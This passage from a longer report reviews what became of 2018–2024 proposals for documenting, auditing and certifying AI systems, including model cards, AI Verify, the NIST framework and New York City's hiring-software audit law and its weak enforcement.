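Even a well-enforced log would reveal less about AI than about websites. The bank can recognise a false certificate for its website at once because it knows which certificates it ordered. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may assume that the bank's rules required the refusal, and a log of test reports would not include the mistake.

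## What became of earlier open proposals for AI auditing and certification

Between 2018 and 2024, researchers, non-profits and governments proposed many ways to document, audit, certify or test AI systems. Nearly all were voluntary, and several were meant to provide something the bank still lacks, such as a certificate for the agent itself.

| Proposal | From | Intended user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
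| Model cards | 2018 | Developers of models | A short description of a model |
| Datasheets for datasets | 2018 | Creators of datasets | Answers to standard questions about the data |
| IEEE's ethics certification, now CertifAIEd | 2018 | Companies and public bodies | A certificate for an AI system |
| ABOUT ML | 2019 | Any organisation building AI | Documents covering a system's whole life |
| Malta's national scheme | 2019 | AI companies | A government certificate |
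| Internal audit framework | 2020 | A developer's own auditors | A report before release |
| ForHumanity's audit criteria | About 2020 | Independent auditors | A finding of compliance |
| Responsible AI Institute's certification | 2020 | Companies using AI in areas such as lending | A certificate for an AI system |
| capAI | 2022 | Providers preparing for the EU's AI Act | An internal review and a public scorecard |
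| AI Verify | 2022 | Companies testing their own AI | A test report |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 2023 | Any organisation | Guidance, without a certificate |
| AI audit standards boards | 2024 | Auditors and regulators | Audit rules that experts keep up to date |

### Model cards and datasheets

Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that every published model come with a card of a page or two stating its intended uses, its test results and how those results differ between groups of people. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, in which a dataset's creators explain why and how they collected it and which uses they advise against. They took the idea from electronics, where even simple components come with a sheet describing their limits.

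Model cards spread widely, helped by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, which displays the card on each model's front page. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 cards on the site and found that developers usually filled in the section on training but often left out limitations and test results, the information a bank choosing a model would most want.

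Developers also write model cards without an auditor, and nobody has to check them. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, argue that tools for responsible AI have been hard to put into practice. They say many of these tools focus too much on technical staff, and that the tools' instructions are often too general or too narrow.

Through its ABOUT ML project, the Partnership on AI tried to combine the various documentation proposals. It published a reference document and tested the approach in pilots, but ABOUT ML has not become the industry's common format.

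The basic idea of documenting models has had more success than any one format. Developers that sign the transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to fill in a standard documentation form. NIST's zero draft of July 2026 also covers documenting models and datasets. If a standards body adopts it, auditors will have an agreed list of facts to look for in a model card.

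### Audit procedures with few tests

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji and colleagues from Google and the Partnership on AI described how a company could audit its own AI before release. Suppose the vendor of the bank's agent followed their procedure:

1. Its internal auditors decide which harms to examine, such as wrongly refused refunds.
2. They find out who built each part of the agent and who made the main decisions.
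3. They collect documents, including the model card.
4. They test the agent, looking especially for the failures that would do most damage.
5. They compare the results with the company's principles and recommend whether to release the agent.

Raji and colleagues proposed a procedure for internal audits and illustrated it with invented products. Internal auditors can see code and data that outsiders can't, but their employer can ignore or bury their report. Companies rarely publish such audits, so outsiders cannot count how many companies have used the procedure.

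Kim and colleagues have a more recent framework of their own, which gives an outside assessor interview questions, a table of good practices and a report template. They tried it on two real systems, one that labels business documents and one that helps a public agency allocate housing, and six experts commented on it. The results were encouraging, but the researchers say larger and longer studies are needed to establish whether the framework works.

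capAI had a narrower purpose. Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, mostly at Oxford, wrote it to help companies assess themselves under the AI Act, which was still a draft. It takes a company through design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement of a system. The company keeps the detailed review to itself and publishes a scorecard. Legislators changed the Act before adopting it in 2024, by which time European standards bodies were already working on standards to support it. The first of these, EN 18286, now gives a presumption of conformity, whereas capAI offers no legal advantage.

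The research literature contains many more procedures that few people have tried. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews audits that look beyond the model to how its parts, users and surroundings work together. For the bank, such an audit would examine the agent together with its refund tool, the payment system and the staff who approve large refunds. Davis and colleagues searched six databases in November 2024, added papers from their own collection and screened 4,259 documents, of which 58 met their criteria.

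| Finding | Share of the 58 documents |
|---|---|
| Only propose or conceptualise an audit approach | 65.5% |
| Use the term "auditor" | 44.8% |
| Refer to an established standard or certification | Fewer than 5%, so at most two documents |

The documents proposed more than 28 approaches for assessing 33 different qualities, from accuracy to trust. Some were presented as system audits but measured only the model. Nearly three-quarters of the audits were internal, which Davis and colleagues link to the difficulty outsiders have getting access. They contrast these practices with aviation, where independent auditors follow a standard and test the whole system for faults that arise from combining its parts.

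The review behind these figures covered only audits of whole systems, relied mainly on academic databases, and excluded ISO and IEEE standards as inaccessible or underdeveloped. It may therefore have missed commercial audits that follow a standard. Still, the researchers who proposed new methods seldom built on an existing standard, so their results are hard to compare.

### Four attempts at certification

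IEEE began work on an ethics certification in 2018, five years before ISO and IEC published the standard 42001. Its programme, later renamed CertifAIEd, has criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An assessor authorised by IEEE chooses the criteria that suit the system and its risks. An early project in Vienna examined software that sorted customers' emails for the city's utility company. IEEE still runs the programme and also certifies professionals.

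Choosing criteria case by case makes sense because an email sorter and a medical device can do different kinds of harm. But to compare two certificates, a buyer has to find out which criteria the assessor used for each. Many companies also had little reason to pay for the mark, since no major law required it and few large customers asked for it.

ForHumanity, a non-profit, tried to make criteria less open to interpretation. Its volunteers write detailed requirements that a company either meets or fails, and independent auditors are supposed to check compliance. ForHumanity trains and examines prospective auditors but does not audit companies itself. This avoids one of the conflicts of interest in AIUC-1, whose owner also tests the agents. However, a ForHumanity qualification does not carry the same standing as accreditation by a national body such as ANAB or UKAS.

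In 2019 Malta's government announced what it called the world's first national certification programme for AI, run by its Digital Innovation Authority. The authority already had a voluntary scheme for certifying blockchain technology, with registered auditors and a requirement to keep logs for later investigation. But a Maltese certificate had little value to a buyer in Germany or the United States. The AI Act then introduced common rules for the whole EU, and Malta gave the authority a role in enforcing them.

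The Responsible AI Institute, then called AI Global, announced in 2020 that it would develop a certification mark with the World Economic Forum and a research institute at the University of Toronto. It hoped the mark would be recognized internationally. The Responsible AI Institute has since focused more on membership, assessments and guidance, much of it based on standards written by others, including ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework.

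Reliable certificate counts are hard to find for all four schemes, and none has an equivalent of the annual ISO survey. Numbers of members, trained assessors or volunteers can suggest how much interest a scheme attracted, but not how many AI systems passed.

### AI Verify and the NIST framework

Singapore's government chose to offer free software, AI Verify, instead of a certificate. A company runs the software on its own computers to test a model's fairness, robustness and explainability, and answers questions about how it manages the system. The software produces a report that the company can show to customers, but there is no pass mark, and nobody outside the company has to check the answers.

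Singapore released its AI Verify testing software as a pilot in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT. The first version could test models that classify or predict from tables and images, but not chatbots. In 2023 the government made the code open source and set up a foundation to develop it with companies. The foundation released a separate tool for language models in 2024, and later ran a pilot that paired companies using generative AI with specialist testing firms. It has many corporate members, but membership does not show that a company has tested a product with the software.

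AI Verify was easier to update than an ISO standard because its owners could release new code without an international vote. They also published tables that match its checks to the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, so companies can reuse the work.

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. It groups the work of managing AI risk under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Under the framework, the refund agent's vendor would decide who is responsible, identify who could lose money, measure how often the agent makes mistakes, and act on the results. In 2024 NIST added a profile that applies the framework to generative AI.

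Agarwal and Nene criticise the framework for lacking the detailed procedures needed to apply it consistently. Kim and colleagues add that NIST intended it mainly for organisations' internal use. It has no certificate or register of users, so nobody can count how many companies follow it. A company can say that it is "aligned" with the framework regardless of how much work it has done.

The lack of a certificate probably also helped the framework spread. Companies could use part of it for free without risking a failed audit, and other organisations could build on it. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that substantially follows NIST's generative AI profile can use this in its defence in some cases. The framework has become a common reference for managing AI risks, but customers still can't tell from it whether a particular company manages them well.

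### New York makes audits compulsory

New York City addressed the lack of demand for audits by requiring employers to buy them. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in force since July 2023, covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers must have an independent auditor examine the software every year, and they must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

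The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, called the selection rate. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if it publishes a very poor result, although publishing it might help an applicant sue. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 often prompts further investigation under the "four-fifths rule", but it doesn't prove discrimination.

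### Eighteen audit reports from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) asked 155 Cornell University students to look for the audits as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, along with their pages on two job sites, for up to 30 minutes each. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

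| Employers | Number | Published an audit report | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit report and a notice. The sample wasn't typical of the city's employers, since it came largely from companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The researchers also added employers already known to have published audits, which would tend to raise the count.

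The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs didn't count because a human gave its score less weight than other factors. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because they can't tell which employers the law covers.

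Employers also had a reason to keep bad results private. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but a discrimination case can cost much more. In a related study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, but auditors in the related study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level.

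### Different readings of the same rules

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits, in 44 reports by 11 auditors. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding that few individual ratios were low, because each audit reports many ratios and a single low one is enough to count the audit in the 53%.

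Under the city's rules, an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, because the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. But 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to consider when finding the highest rate.

The audits also used very different data. The rules allow "test data" if an employer has too few real applicants. One auditor used software to generate random scores for imaginary applicants, which could show little about how the tool treated real ones. An employer may also rely on data pooled from several companies. Readers often couldn't tell how much of it, if any, came from the employer that published the audit.

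Missing information about applicants caused a larger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. To illustrate the method Gerchick and colleagues used with invented numbers, suppose 100 applicants to one employer did not state their sex.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
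| Men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women, as reported | 200 | 80 | 40% | 0.80 |
| Women, if all 100 others were women and the tool rejected them | 300 | 80 | 27% | 0.53 |
| Women, if all 100 others were women and the tool selected them | 300 | 180 | 60% | 1.20 |

The true ratio could be much lower or higher than the published figure of 0.80. Under these extreme assumptions, 70% of the impact ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might have been below 0.8. That share fell to 28% if the missing applicants belonged to each group in the same proportions as the others. Many results that appeared acceptable were uncertain even under this milder assumption.

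An agreed audit standard could have settled which groups to compare, when to allow invented data and how much missing information makes an audit worthless. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city left much of this to auditors or a future standards body, including how to get access to the software and how to interpret the evidence. Lam and colleagues proposed a method for these audits in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), but auditors had been publishing reports for months by then.

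### Weak enforcement of the New York law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints. Applicants were unlikely to complain about software they didn't know an employer had used. In mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

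The city had an enforcement workbook and a technology office that could have helped, but the department used neither when deciding whether companies had complied. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better and asking employers to demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

Enforcement may become stricter. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research division. The law firm advises companies to make a list of the automated hiring tools they use.

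Better enforcement would probably produce more published audits, but they wouldn't be comparable unless the city also specified how auditors should do the calculations and handle missing data.

### The proposal for audit standards boards

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim et al., 2024) argued that a single fixed standard for AI audits would not be enough and could do harm. A developer could satisfy an outdated standard while its newer models created risks that the standard's writers had not considered. The paper proposed permanent boards of experts to update audit methods and oversee how auditors applied them, drawing on experience in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

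New York's experience supports part of their case. A board could have noticed the ratios above 1 within months and told auditors how to correct them. But it would have needed authority over auditors, and when AI auditing is voluntary, that authority has no obvious source.

Nobody has yet created a board with that authority for AI. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues proposed remains a plan, and developers don't have to hire evaluators that follow AEF-1.

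### Why some proposals lasted

Cost and convenience explain much of the difference. A developer can write a model card in a few hours and publish it on Hugging Face. Certification costs money and applicants can fail, so companies usually seek it when a customer or a law gives them a reason. The early AI certificates arrived before many buyers asked for them. By the time large companies wanted evidence about AI vendors, they could ask for ISO/IEC 42001, and later AIUC-1, instead.

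ISO/IEC 42001 also had advantages that had little to do with its quality. Its structure was familiar from ISO 27001, certification firms could sell both to the same clients, and accreditation bodies already had agreements to recognise one another's work. IEEE and ForHumanity had to train assessors and persuade buyers to trust a new mark, while Malta's certificate depended on the reputation of one small country's authority.

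Proposals could spread despite vague criteria. The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 both leave companies to set their own limits, which made them easier to adopt but also made adoption weaker evidence of safety. New York's law specified the calculations more precisely, but employers could decide that it didn't apply to them, and auditors could choose between very different kinds of data.

Changes in the law hurt the proposals most closely tied to a particular legal moment, such as capAI and Malta's national certificate.

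Some earlier proposals partly succeeded even though they were replaced. Model cards and datasheets influenced later documentation requirements, even where the new forms have different names. State law and company policies now draw on the NIST framework. These proposals changed what people expect developers to document, but they did much less to establish who should check it. The bank can now expect a model card from most serious developers, but it will usually have to take the developer's word for its contents.
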